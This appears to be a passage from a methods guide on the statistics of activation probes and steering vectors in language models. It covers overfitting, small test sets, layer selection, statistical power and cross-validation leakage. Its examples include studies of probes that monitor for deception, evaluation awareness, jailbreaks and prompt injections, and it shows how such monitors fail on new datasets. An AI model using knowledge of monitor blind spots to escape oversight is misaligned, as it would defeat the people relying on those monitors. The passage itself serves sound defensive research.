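2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. This sum equals 2^N, meaning that every labelling fits, as long as N is at most d + 1. It falls to half of 2^N when N is 2(d + 1). In 4,096 dimensions these limits are 4,097 and 8,194 examples. The change is abrupt: with 7,500 examples almost every labelling still fits, and with 9,000 almost none does. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence at all until the training set is about twice as large as the number of dimensions.

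Probes built from a difference of means have less freedom to fit the data, but their training scores are inflated too, because each training example is part of its own class's mean and so pulls the probe's direction slightly towards itself. Suppose the labels are random, each class has n examples, and the activations vary equally in d directions. The two classes will then appear about √(2d/n) standard deviations apart on the training data. For d = 4,096 and n = 250, the separation is 5.7 and the training AUROC is almost 1. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, but even with d = 100 and the same n, the separation is 0.9 and the training AUROC is 0.74.

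### Small test sets

New items remove this problem and leave ordinary sampling error. If a probe classifies 15 of 20 new items correctly, its accuracy is 75%, and the 95% *Wilson interval* runs from 53% to 89%. For an observed accuracy p on n items, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n), is unreliable in small samples. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

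Researchers who compare an accuracy with 50% also need to know how far it can differ from 50% by chance. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) studied this for brain recordings. According to *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, they showed that classifiers can reach 70% accuracy on small two-class datasets whose labels carry no information. They proposed a significance threshold based on the binomial distribution. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* applies this threshold to recordings of brain activity. With 200 trials and two classes, accuracy must exceed 56% to be significant at the 0.05 level and 61% at the 0.001 level. The same formula gives the other thresholds in this table.

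| Test items | 95% interval for an observed 75% | Accuracy to exceed at the 0.05 level (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53–89% | 70% |
| 80 | 65–83% | 58.75% |
| 200 | 69–80% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 72–78% | 52.6% |

AUROC is no more precise. Its standard error is about √(1/(6m)) for a useless probe tested on m positive and m negative items. With 25 of each, an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66 is compatible with guessing.

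These figures assume that the test items were not used in training. Cross-validation uses each item for both training and testing, so its results need more caution. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) reports simple experiments at sample sizes common in brain imaging, which found error bars of around ±10 percentage points for 100 samples. The standard error across folds, which many researchers report, strongly underestimated these error bars. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted Varoquaux's simulations to AUROC and likewise found that the error bars were often too narrow, even for artificial data with well-behaved distributions and folds of equal size.

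### Choosing the best layer

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers, none of which holds any information about the label, and tests each probe on 50 items, half of them positive. Each accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of √(0.25/50), or 7.1 points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer scores about 65% on average. The best layer's score exceeds 62%, the one-sided 0.05 threshold for a single test on 50 items, in roughly two such studies out of three.

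| Test items | Best of 8 useless layers | Best of 32 | Best of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 65% | 67% |
| 200 | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 53% | 54% |

Adding test items reduces this overstatement much more than testing fewer layers does. With 1,000 items, the best of 80 uninformative layers averages only 54% accuracy.

The table treats the layers as independent, but neighbouring layers have similar activations, and their probes make many of the same mistakes. If every pair of layers has correlation r, all the layers share part of the sampling error, and choosing the best layer inflates accuracy only through the part they don't share. The average inflation is therefore multiplied by √(1 − r). For 32 layers and 50 items, the best layer averages about 60% when r is 0.5 and 55% when r is 0.9. The shared error averages out over many studies, but in any one study it can raise all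 the layers together, so ten neighbouring layers above chance are weaker evidence than ten independent results.

Reporting only the best layer also overstates the accuracy of useful probes. If probes at all 32 layers had a true accuracy of 75% and independent errors, the best would score about 87% on a 50-item test.

Steering studies usually search over strengths as well as layers. In the running example, the effect on a single item has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the average over 50 items has the same standard error of 7.1 points. The best of 32 useless combinations of layer and strength would show a gain of up to 15 points, and less if the combinations are correlated.

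In their study of evaluation awareness, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues selected six of their 480 probes, one per training set, by AUROC on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. They used the same prompts to set the classification threshold and to compute the six AUROCs they report, which range from 0.642 to 0.829. These AUROCs therefore don't measure performance on data held out from the choice of layer.

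Choosing the best of 80 layers inflates the AUROC too little to explain the results. The paper lists 400 prompts for this set. If half were test prompts and half came from real use, a useless probe's AUROC would have a standard error of 0.029, and the best of 80 independent useless probes would average about 0.57. The chosen probe scored 0.816. The random probes, which scored 0.517, are a slightly lenient comparison because they were run only at the layer already chosen for the real probe, without their own search over 80 layers.

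A possible overlap between training and test data matters more for the highest score, 0.829. The probe with that score was trained on 280 entries, 70% of the same benchmark subset. Since 280 is 70% of 400, the 400 test prompts may include the training entries, but the authors do not say whether they do. The final probe does not have this problem because it was trained on 203 separately written questions.

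Five other datasets, with about 5,400 prompts, were not used to choose layers or the threshold, so they provide a cleaner test of the six probes. But Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues then used the results on these datasets to pick the final probe, so its accuracy there is the best of six. Only the four deception datasets they examined afterwards played no part in any choice. The probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in those datasets as tests. Researchers with too few items to set some aside for choosing settings can use nested cross-validation.

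### Why significant results exaggerate

Selection also happens when a study makes only one comparison, if researchers report or publish the result only when it is significant. Suppose steering improves a score by 10 points on average, and the effect varies across items with a standard deviation of 50 points, giving a standardised effect of 10/50 = 0.2. With 20 items, each measured with and without steering, the standard error is 50/√20 = 11.2 points. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 11.2 = 21.9 points from zero, which is more than twice the true effect. The study has a power of about 15%, and significant estimates average about 28 points, 2.8 times the true effect.

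Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. They also compute the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign, which here is about 1.5%. For a true effect D and a standard error s, and with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution,

power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s).

To find the exaggeration ratio, they simulate many estimates from a bell curve with mean D and standard deviation s, keep those more than 1.96s from zero, and divide their average size by D. For a standardised effect of 0.2, the normal approximation gives:

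| Pairs | Power | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 2.8 |
| 50 | 29% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 52% | 1.4 |
| 200 | 81% | 1.1 |

When power is low, an estimate reaches significance mainly because noise pushed it in the right direction, so its size is weak evidence of how large the true effect is. Gelman and Carlin therefore reject the idea that a significant result from a small sample is especially impressive because the effect overcame so much noise.

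A sample of thousands can still be small in this sense. One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents had a girl first, against 48% of the others. The 8-point difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios had found differences of around 1 point, ranging from less than 0.3 to about 2, and reaching 3 under poverty and famine. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant estimate from such a survey would on average be about eight times the true size, and it would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

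The assumed effect D must come from outside the study. In the steering example, a researcher who used the typical significant estimate of 28 points as D would calculate a power of about 70% instead of the true 15%. Published estimates from other small studies are biased upward in the same way. Gelman and Carlin recommend using a range of plausible effects based on the wider literature. They find the calculation most useful after a significant result, when researchers are least likely to do it.

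Surveys of other fields suggest that low power is common. Button and colleagues (2013) estimated the power of 730 neuroscience studies, taking the combined result of each of 49 meta-analyses as the true effect, and found a median of 21%. At that power, significant estimates average about 2.2 times the true effect. *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* reports that the median was 8% for the neuroimaging studies among them. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the 730 studies in *Power-up* and objected to summarising them with one number, because power varied greatly between subfields and was extremely low where the meta-analysis had found no effect. The 21% median is therefore a poor guess at the power of any particular study, especially a steering study.

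In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated how large an improvement in accuracy must be for a benchmark to detect it with 80% power. For MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, with 1,725 items, the improvement must be about 1.6 points, but papers that claimed a new best result reported an average gain of 0.6. Card and colleagues also examined 117 comparisons based on human ratings, 69% of which used 100 items or fewer. With 100 items and three raters per item, the most common design, only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1 were detectable under typical conditions. Steering studies that use a judge model to grade a hundred texts have similar difficulty detecting small differences.

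Low power inflates published effects only if significance affects what gets published. In that case, small studies should report larger effects than big ones. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern in the human ratings and found a slight correlation in that direction, but it was far from significant (p = 0.32). So their evidence for low power is stronger than their evidence that published effects are inflated.

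In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) later wrote that he would not typically use these tools himself because they still depend on statistical significance, which he considers a bad way to summarise data. As his objection suggests, a study can avoid the exaggeration by reporting every planned comparison with its interval, because the exaggeration comes from dropping estimates that miss the significance threshold.

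### When few training examples are enough

A probe or vector does not necessarily need thousands of training examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) considered a monitoring team that has caught a model misbehaving only a few times but has many records of normal behaviour. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and tested them on a separate, balanced set. They added 1,750 negative examples for spam emails and 340 for dishonest answers. Compared with training on equal numbers of both classes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty, averaged over the five best-scoring probe designs. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost disappeared.

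The researchers repeated the training with ten different random splits, which matters because one handful of positives may be much more informative than another. A real monitoring team would have only one handful, so it needs to know the spread of results across splits as well as the average. The study is also limited as evidence of transfer because it covers two tasks and probes one layer in each model. When the researchers applied the spam probes to text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points.

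Synthetic examples can partly replace real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write more spam emails (the positive class) based on real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling it with real emails, but using 10 or 20 times as many positives made the probes worse on average. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, so they added less new information than their number suggests.

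For steering vectors, a short calculation shows how the direction settles as the sample grows. Let q be the typical length of the noise in one pair's difference, divided by the length of the true mean difference. In a space with many dimensions, the noise is nearly perpendicular to the true direction, so the cosine similarity between the estimated and true vectors after n pairs is about

1/√(1 + q²/n).

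A cosine of 1 means that the estimated and true directions are identical, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. If the noise in one pair is ten times as long as the true difference, the cosine is 0.41 with 20 pairs, 0.85 with 250, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.99 with 4,000.

Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, observed this kind of levelling-off in two Arabic language models. They built a vector for Cairo dialect from between 1,000 and 12,000 pairs of sentences, each pairing the dialect with standard Arabic. Even 1,000 pairs gave broadly the same direction as the full sample, and from about 4,000 pairs the vectors were nearly indistinguishable at the layers used for steering. If the smaller samples are subsets of the 12,000 pairs, the comparison somewhat overstates the similarity, because the full vector then contains their noise too. The study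 also didn't test samples as small as 20 or 50 pairs. A stable direction can still be the wrong one. If every dialect sentence in the corpus were also informal, adding pairs would give a more precise estimate of a mixture of dialect and informality.

Researchers can obtain a steering vector from a single prompt by adjusting the vector step by step until the model gives a chosen answer. Some of these vectors change the model's behaviour on many other prompts, including whether it refuses harmful requests. But their effectiveness varies widely with the training prompt, so the best vector from a batch is a poor guide to how well a vector trained on another prompt will work. The evidence that such a vector works comes entirely from the test prompts.

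A small training set usually makes a probe or vector worse, which a fair test will reveal. A small test set makes the measurement unreliable, however good the probe is. Using few datasets or models limits how general the claim can be, even if the training and test sets are large. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* makes a related distinction for brain studies: a larger sample makes a result more likely to recur in similar people, but the result may still fail in a different population.

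| What is scarce | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The probe or vector depends on which examples were drawn, and usually works less well | More examples, and repeated training on different samples |
| Test items | The estimate is imprecise, and selection inflates it | More independent test items |
| Datasets or models | The estimate may be precise for the cases tested but says little about others | More datasets or models, or a narrower claim |

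Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained their final probe on 203 questions and tested it on thousands of prompts, so neither sample size is a serious weakness. But they used only one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the study cannot show whether the method works in others.

### Planning a sample size by simulation

Formulas give the statistical power of simple designs, but simulation can estimate it for almost any design. Card and colleagues describe the general method, which is to simulate many datasets in which the effect exists, analyse each one exactly as planned, and count how often the analysis detects the effect.

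Take the running example, with eight datasets of 200 items each. The researchers want to claim that steering works in new models on these datasets, and they consider an average gain of 5 points plausible. They plan a t-test on one average gain per model. With the same variances as before, the simulation has five steps:

1. For each model, draw a true gain from a bell curve with mean 5 and variance 50.
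2. For each dataset, add a deviation with variance 25, and item noise with variance 2,375/200.
3. Average the eight results for each model and run the t-test on the averages.
4. Record the estimated gain and whether it is significant.
5. Repeat 10,000 times.

Power is the share of repetitions in which the estimate is significant and has the right sign. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by 5. With 10,000 repetitions, the simulated power has a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

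Under these assumptions, power is about 22% with five models, 48% with ten, and 82% with 20. With five models, the significant estimates average about 8.4 points instead of 5. Adding items again hardly helps, as power with five models is still about 22% when each dataset has 2,000 items.

A claim about new items in one model is much easier to test. Suppose steering corrects 17.5% of all answers and makes another 7.5% wrong, for a net gain of 10 percentage points. McNemar's test then needs roughly 200 items for 80% power. If steering still changes 25% of the answers but the net gain is 5 points, the test needs almost 800 items.

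Statistical power depends on the share of answers that change as well as on the size of the gain. In a worked example by Card and colleagues, a new model is 2 points more accurate than an old one, and the two agree (both right or both wrong) on 90% of items. A test on 500 items has about 25% power and an exaggeration ratio of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the ratio is 1.1. If the models agreed on 97.5% of items, 500 would be enough for similar power.

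A pilot study can supply the share of changed answers and the other variances if its items resemble those of the main study. Its estimate of the gain is less trustworthy because researchers usually continue only when a pilot looks promising, so they should also simulate several smaller gains. The simulation must include every choice the researchers will make in the real analysis. For example, if they plan to pick the best of 32 layers on the test items, they must do the same in each simulated analysis. Running the simulation again with the gain set to zero will show how often this procedure finds an effect that does not exist.

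## Experiments on data splits: what cross-validation can show

A cross-validated score can support a claim about new questions, wordings or datasets, depending on which items the researcher keeps out of training together. On one benchmark of malicious prompts, for example, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.996 with random folds and 0.912 with whole datasets held out.

### Ways to split the data

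Take the eight datasets of 200 items from the running example, and suppose that each dataset contains 20 questions in the same ten wordings.

In a *random split*, the researcher shuffles all 1,600 items and divides them into, say, five folds. A stratified version also keeps the share of positive examples the same in every fold. With either split, the training data contains about seven of the nine other wordings of a typical test item's question, so a probe can score well by recognising the question. A random split supports a claim about new items only if the items are unrelated.

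In a *grouped split*, the researcher assigns all the examples in a group to the same fold. Grouping by question keeps all ten wordings of a question together, so the result supports a claim about new questions. To support a claim about new wordings, the researcher needs to group by template, training on some templates and testing on the others.

With eight datasets, *leave-one-dataset-out* means training a probe on seven, testing it on the eighth, and repeating this until each dataset has been the test set. Each round trains a new probe, so the result supports a claim about the training procedure rather than about any single probe. Researchers can hold out model families in the same way.

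Researchers can use *nested cross-validation* to make choices such as which layer to probe. For each outer test fold, they run a second cross-validation within the remaining data, pick the layer with the best inner score, retrain the probe at that layer, and then score the outer fold. The inner folds must also keep related items together, or the inner loop will favour layers where related items are easy to recognise.

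| Split | What never appears in both training and test data | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | the same item | new items, if items are unrelated |
| Grouped by question | a question or its variants | new questions from the same datasets |
| Grouped by template | a template | new prompt wordings |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | a dataset | new datasets similar to those in the collection |
| Nested, around any of these | as for the outer split | the same claim, for a procedure that chooses its own layer and settings |

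### Why folds are not independent

Researchers often report the average score over K folds and divide the standard deviation across folds by √K to get a standard error. This treats the folds as independent experiments, but in ten-fold cross-validation any two training sets share eight ninths of their items, so the ten probes make similar mistakes. Each test item is also used for training in the other nine rounds.

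Let v be the variance of one fold's score and c the covariance between the scores of two folds. The variance of the average is

v/K + (K − 1)c/K,

while the usual estimate comes out at (v − c)/K on average. It is too small by exactly c whenever c is positive.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no formula applied to a single run of K-fold cross-validation can estimate the variance of the run's mean score without bias for every kind of data. This is because the expected product of two folds' scores equals their covariance plus the square of the true mean score. Researchers can't determine the true mean from one run, so they can't separate the covariance from the squared mean.

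Nadeau and Bengio (2003) filled the gap with an assumption, namely that the correlation between two rounds equals the share of the data used for testing. If s is the standard deviation between folds, the squared standard error changes from s²/K to

s² × (1/K + n_test/n_train).

For ten folds, the factor in brackets is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211 instead of 0.1, so the standard error is √2.11, or about 1.45, times as large. For five folds, it is 1.5 times as large. Suppose ten folds give an average accuracy of 78% with a standard deviation of 6 points. The usual 95% interval, from a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, runs from 73.7% to 82.3%, and the corrected interval runs from 71.8% to 84.2%.

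Nadeau and Bengio designed the correction for repeated random splits. It is an approximation when used with ordinary folds, and the correlation it assumes can be too high or too low. But it prevents researchers from badly understating the standard error when they repeat cross-validation. Ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation produce 100 scores, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.1s. The corrected value is 0.35s, and further repeats barely reduce it because they reuse the same items.

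Even the corrected interval accounts only for variation within the researcher's data. If all the items come from one dataset, the folds contain no information about how much results differ between datasets.

### Random folds against whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured that difference for probes that detect malicious prompts. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other data that a model processes). The harmless prompts come from sources such as the Enron email archive and collections of ordinary instructions.

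Fomin recorded the activation at the end of the user's message in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and trained a logistic regression on it to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. The AUROC was 0.996 with five random folds and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. Fomin then merged the smallest dataset into another with the same system prompt and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn. The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4% with random folds.

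The same pattern appeared in all four models:

| Model | AUROC, random folds | AUROC, datasets held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUROCs for Qwen-3.5-2B actually differ by 16.9 points, so one of the printed figures must be slightly off. The random-fold scores are almost identical across the models and do not show that the two Qwen probes would do much worse on new datasets.

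The problem did not show up on official test sets either, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training data. For the dataset with the largest difference, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when the probe was trained without any data from that dataset. For the dataset with the smallest difference, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. Fomin computed the two accuracies on different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

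Accuracy also varies widely between datasets around the average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where injections are hidden in the output of software tools, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Fomin reports a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUROC of 0.912, calculated as if the prompts were independent. If each dataset is treated as a single observation instead, the 17 accuracies have a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points, which gives a t-interval of about 72% to 89%.

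Fomin selected the layer and token position for each model by accuracy on the held-out datasets. This biases the held-out scores upward, so the true gap may be somewhat larger. The choice of layer can change accuracy a lot on individual datasets. For BIPIA, a set of instructions embedded in emails, code and tables, accuracy was 63% at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 7% at layer 19. Nested cross-validation would choose the layer for each held-out dataset using only the other 16.

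Holding out a dataset is a weaker test when a similar dataset stays in the training data. Fomin also held out entire categories of prompts. When AdvBench and HarmBench were both left out of training, accuracy on harmful requests dropped from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and injections, leaving out the whole category made little further difference.

### How a probe can learn the source instead of the label

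Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can classify a prompt correctly by detecting its source. For example, it can label anything that resembles an Enron email as harmless and anything that resembles a request for a particular secret password as an attack. This works with random folds because every test prompt comes from a source that is also in the training data.

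Given the dataset sizes, a classifier that uses only the share of malicious prompts in each prompt's dataset as its score would reach an AUROC of about 0.97 on this benchmark. If it always predicted the more common label in each dataset, it would be right about 90% of the time. A cross-validated AUROC of 0.996 is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, because the natural comparison is with 0.97, not 0.5.

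The activations contain information about which dataset an input came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset from the raw activations and got 89.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 96.6% with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of numbers, most of them zero.

To check whether single-class datasets explain the gap, Fomin repeated the comparison on mixed datasets, where the source alone doesn't determine the label. The gap still averaged 12.5 points across five of these datasets, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2, so testing on single-class data does not fully explain it. Training on single-class data could still contribute, since a probe that learned to recognise sources in training could fail on mixed data.

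This check left out BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. Including it raises the reported gap to 41.1 points, which does not fit the main results. If the average weights each dataset by size, the gap on BIPIA would have to be about 91 points to produce that figure. But accuracy on BIPIA is 63.1% in the main results, so the gap there can be at most 37 points. The 12.5-point gap is safer to cite.

Fomin then looked for the features responsible. He took the 50 sparse-autoencoder features with the most weight in the probe and measured how each one's weight changed when each dataset was removed from training. Fourteen features lost more than half their weight, or changed sign, when one of the datasets was removed. But deleting all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard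 remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions that identify them, changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

### What the spread between datasets does to a confidence interval

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, ran a similar comparison on 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts. The study shares an author, the model (Llama-3.1-8B) and all 18 of the earlier datasets with the previous study, so it isn't an independent confirmation. But it compares five probe designs and reports how much the results vary.

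Accuracy on held-out datasets had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30, depending on the design. David and colleagues contrast this with 0.01 between random folds, but the two numbers are on different scales. The 0.01 is in percentage points of AUROC (99.80% ± 0.01%), which is 0.0001 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

A comparison on one scale is possible for the seven datasets that contain both classes, since AUROC is undefined for the other 22. The linear probe averaged 0.814 on them, with a standard deviation of 0.164. The resulting 95% intervals have little in common:

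| Linear probe | Average AUROC | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random folds, with the Nadeau-Bengio correction | 0.998 | 0.0001 | 0.9978 to 0.9982 |
| Seven held-out datasets, t-interval | 0.814 | 0.164 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The second interval is several hundred times as wide as the first and lies entirely below it. The first interval is a reasonable estimate for more prompts from the same 29 sources, but for a new source it is too high and far too narrow. Even the second is probably too narrow, because any two of the seven probes share 27 of their 28 training datasets.

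Treating prompts as independent samples would also make the held-out results look more precise than they are. The linear probe classified 77.5% of held-out prompts correctly. If the 168,440 prompts were independent, the margin of error would be 0.2 points. With a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points between 29 datasets, the margin for an average over datasets is about 10 points.

The probe's accuracy on one new dataset is even more uncertain, because results for single datasets vary more than their average does. All five designs were less than 3% accurate on APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations about using software tools, because they flagged nearly all the conversations as malicious. The linear probe was 97.5% accurate on SafeGuard, a mixed benchmark.

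The difference between splits is also larger at the strict thresholds a monitoring system would use. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts under random folds. On the seven mixed datasets it caught 38.9% on average, even though David and colleagues set a new threshold for each dataset. An AUROC close to 1 is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks a monitor would miss in a new setting.

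The result also depends on whether researchers average the AUROCs of the held-out datasets or pool all the predictions and compute one AUROC. Pooling compares scores from different probes, each trained with a different dataset held out, and those scores may not be on the same scale. One of the nonlinear designs had an average AUROC of 0.844 but a pooled AUROC of 0.747. Fomin's 0.912 is a pooled value. Pooling allowed him to include the single-class datasets, but part of his gap may come from mismatched scales. A report should give both values and list the datasets that contribute to each.

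### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test items gets into training. A random split is likely to cause leakage whenever a dataset contains related items, and researchers often don't know that their dataset does.

In one experiment in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on random, unrelated data and trained a probe to tell their activations apart. The scores were suspiciously close to 1. Averaging activations over all tokens had produced identical or nearly identical vectors for some short or formulaic answers, and random folds had put copies of the same vector in both training and test data. Zolfaghari found these *duplicate activations* by comparing the vectors bit by bit, and then kept each cluster of duplicates in one fold.

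The AUROC was still between 0.99 and 1.00 after the correction, so the result did not depend on the leakage from duplicates. The paper gives no figure from before the correction, so readers cannot tell how much the duplicates had added. In the main experiment, grouping by question had little effect, lowering the AUROC by 0.019 in one model and by less than 0.007 in most.

*Sibling rows*, which are built from the same source item, are a more familiar problem. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, admits that earlier work on the same model built several rows from each item and split them at random, so siblings of test rows ended up in training. The new version splits by question and checks in code that no question appears on both sides of the split.

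Even careful grouping fails if the group labels are wrong. In one of Kirin's datasets, the identifiers came from row numbers, and items from different school subjects shared identifiers. A probe that picks the best of several candidate answers had an accuracy of 0.669 (chance is 0.28) on a split with these identifiers on both sides, and 0.627 after Kirin removed the 195 affected items. Kirin had also changed how the score handles ties, which lowers results by up to 0.008, so leakage may not account for the whole 0.042 drop.

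Information can also leak between *neighbouring positions* in one text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models long sequences of letters produced by 40 random processes with hidden states. They then trained probes to recover what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state at each point. They trained the probes on a random 20% of the last 5,000 positions in a sequence and tested them on the other 80%. With that split, 89% of test positions have a training position within five tokens, and nearby positions share almost all of their context.

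Balcells and colleagues therefore also tried splits into contiguous blocks and tests on entirely new sequences. They report similar results except at some settings of one of their four families of processes. Each family supplies ten of the 40 processes, so even a severe drop in part of one family would hardly change the median. Results on the stricter splits should be reported for each process, or at least for the worst one.

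Holding out whole datasets can still leave duplicates between the training and test data. Fomin searched the benchmark for copies shared between datasets and found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates, all of them harmless. A probe tested on one harmless dataset may therefore have been trained on some of the same prompts from another. This would make the held-out scores slightly too high, and Fomin expects removing the duplicates to widen the gap, if it has any effect.

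### Results under stricter splits

Some findings hold up under a stricter split. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* describes probes that detect a planted error in a chain of arithmetic steps, with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants under stratified folds. Because the 1,400 chains were built from only 500 problems, the researchers repeated the analysis with whole problems held out. They also trained probes on four of the five error types and tested them on the fifth. They report that the probes still detected errors in both checks.

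The second check, which holds out a type of error, is more informative than the first, which holds out problems. Twelve templates generated all 500 problems, so held-out problems are likely to repeat the training sentences with different numbers. If the probe detects a type of error it wasn't trained on, such as a wrong unit when the training errors were all wrong numbers, that is better evidence that it responds to errors in general. Neither check tests the probe on arithmetic problems written in another style.

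Zolfaghari's main experiment used two fine-tuned versions of each of five models, one trained on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers. Probes were trained to tell the two versions' activations apart. After training on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU exam questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded TruthfulQA questions.

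One possible reason a probe worked on new subjects but not on new wordings is that the MMLU activations came from the same two versions of each model. As in the experiment with unrelated data, a probe can succeed there by detecting which version produced the activations, whether or not it has learned anything about honesty. Another is that Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment and may have used different fine-tuning settings for the rewording test, which may explain part of the drop. The two results show that success on a second dataset does not guarantee success on new wordings, but the reason is unclear.

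Deception probes have also performed unevenly across datasets. Zolfaghari cites *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), where probes trained on simple honest and dishonest prompts sometimes fell to near-chance accuracy on kinds of dishonesty unlike those in the training data.

A split without leakage can still fail to rule out a wrong explanation. Kirin trained probes to predict, from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, whether its eventual answer to a logic puzzle would be correct. With no question in both the training and test sets, the AUROC was 0.758. But models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe that recognises difficulty will also do well on new questions. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the model's confidence in its tokens plus simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe did.

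Kirin therefore compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it did so in 48% of 56 pairs, with an interval from 31% to 66%. Those 56 pairs came from only 20 problems, too few to show whether the probe transfers.

### Nested cross-validation with 200 label shuffles

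When data are scarce, researchers can combine nested cross-validation with a permutation test. Suppose they have 100 unrelated items, 50 in each class, and want to choose among 128 combinations of 32 layers and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small).

1. Divide the items into five outer folds of 20, with ten of each class in every fold.
2. Set one outer fold aside. Divide the other 80 items into four inner folds of 20.
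3. For each of the 128 combinations, train on 60 items and test on 20, four times, and average the scores.
4. Take the best combination, retrain on all 80 items, and score the 20 that were set aside.
5. Repeat for the other outer folds and combine the 100 predictions into one accuracy.
6. Shuffle the 100 labels and run steps 1 to 5 again from the start. Do this 200 times.

Any step that learns from the data, such as scaling the activations or reducing their dimensions, has to be fitted inside the loops on training items only. One pass requires 5 × (128 × 4 + 1) = 2,565 fits, and the real analysis plus 200 shuffles requires about 516,000. Linear probes train quickly enough to make this practical.

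If b of the 200 shuffled analyses score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(200 + 1).

As in the paired permutation test, the count includes the real result, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, however good the probe is. A paper that reports p < 0.001 from 200 shuffles contains an error. For p < 0.05, at most nine shuffles may match or beat the real score. With Holm's method, a result from 200 shuffles can still be significant in a family of 10 hypotheses, where the first threshold is 0.005, but not in a family of 11.

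Using 200 shuffles also leaves some randomness in the p-value. Its standard error is about 0.015 when the p-value is near 0.05, so another 200 shuffles could easily move the result across the threshold. A researcher who gets a borderline value should run several thousand shuffles and fix the number before starting.

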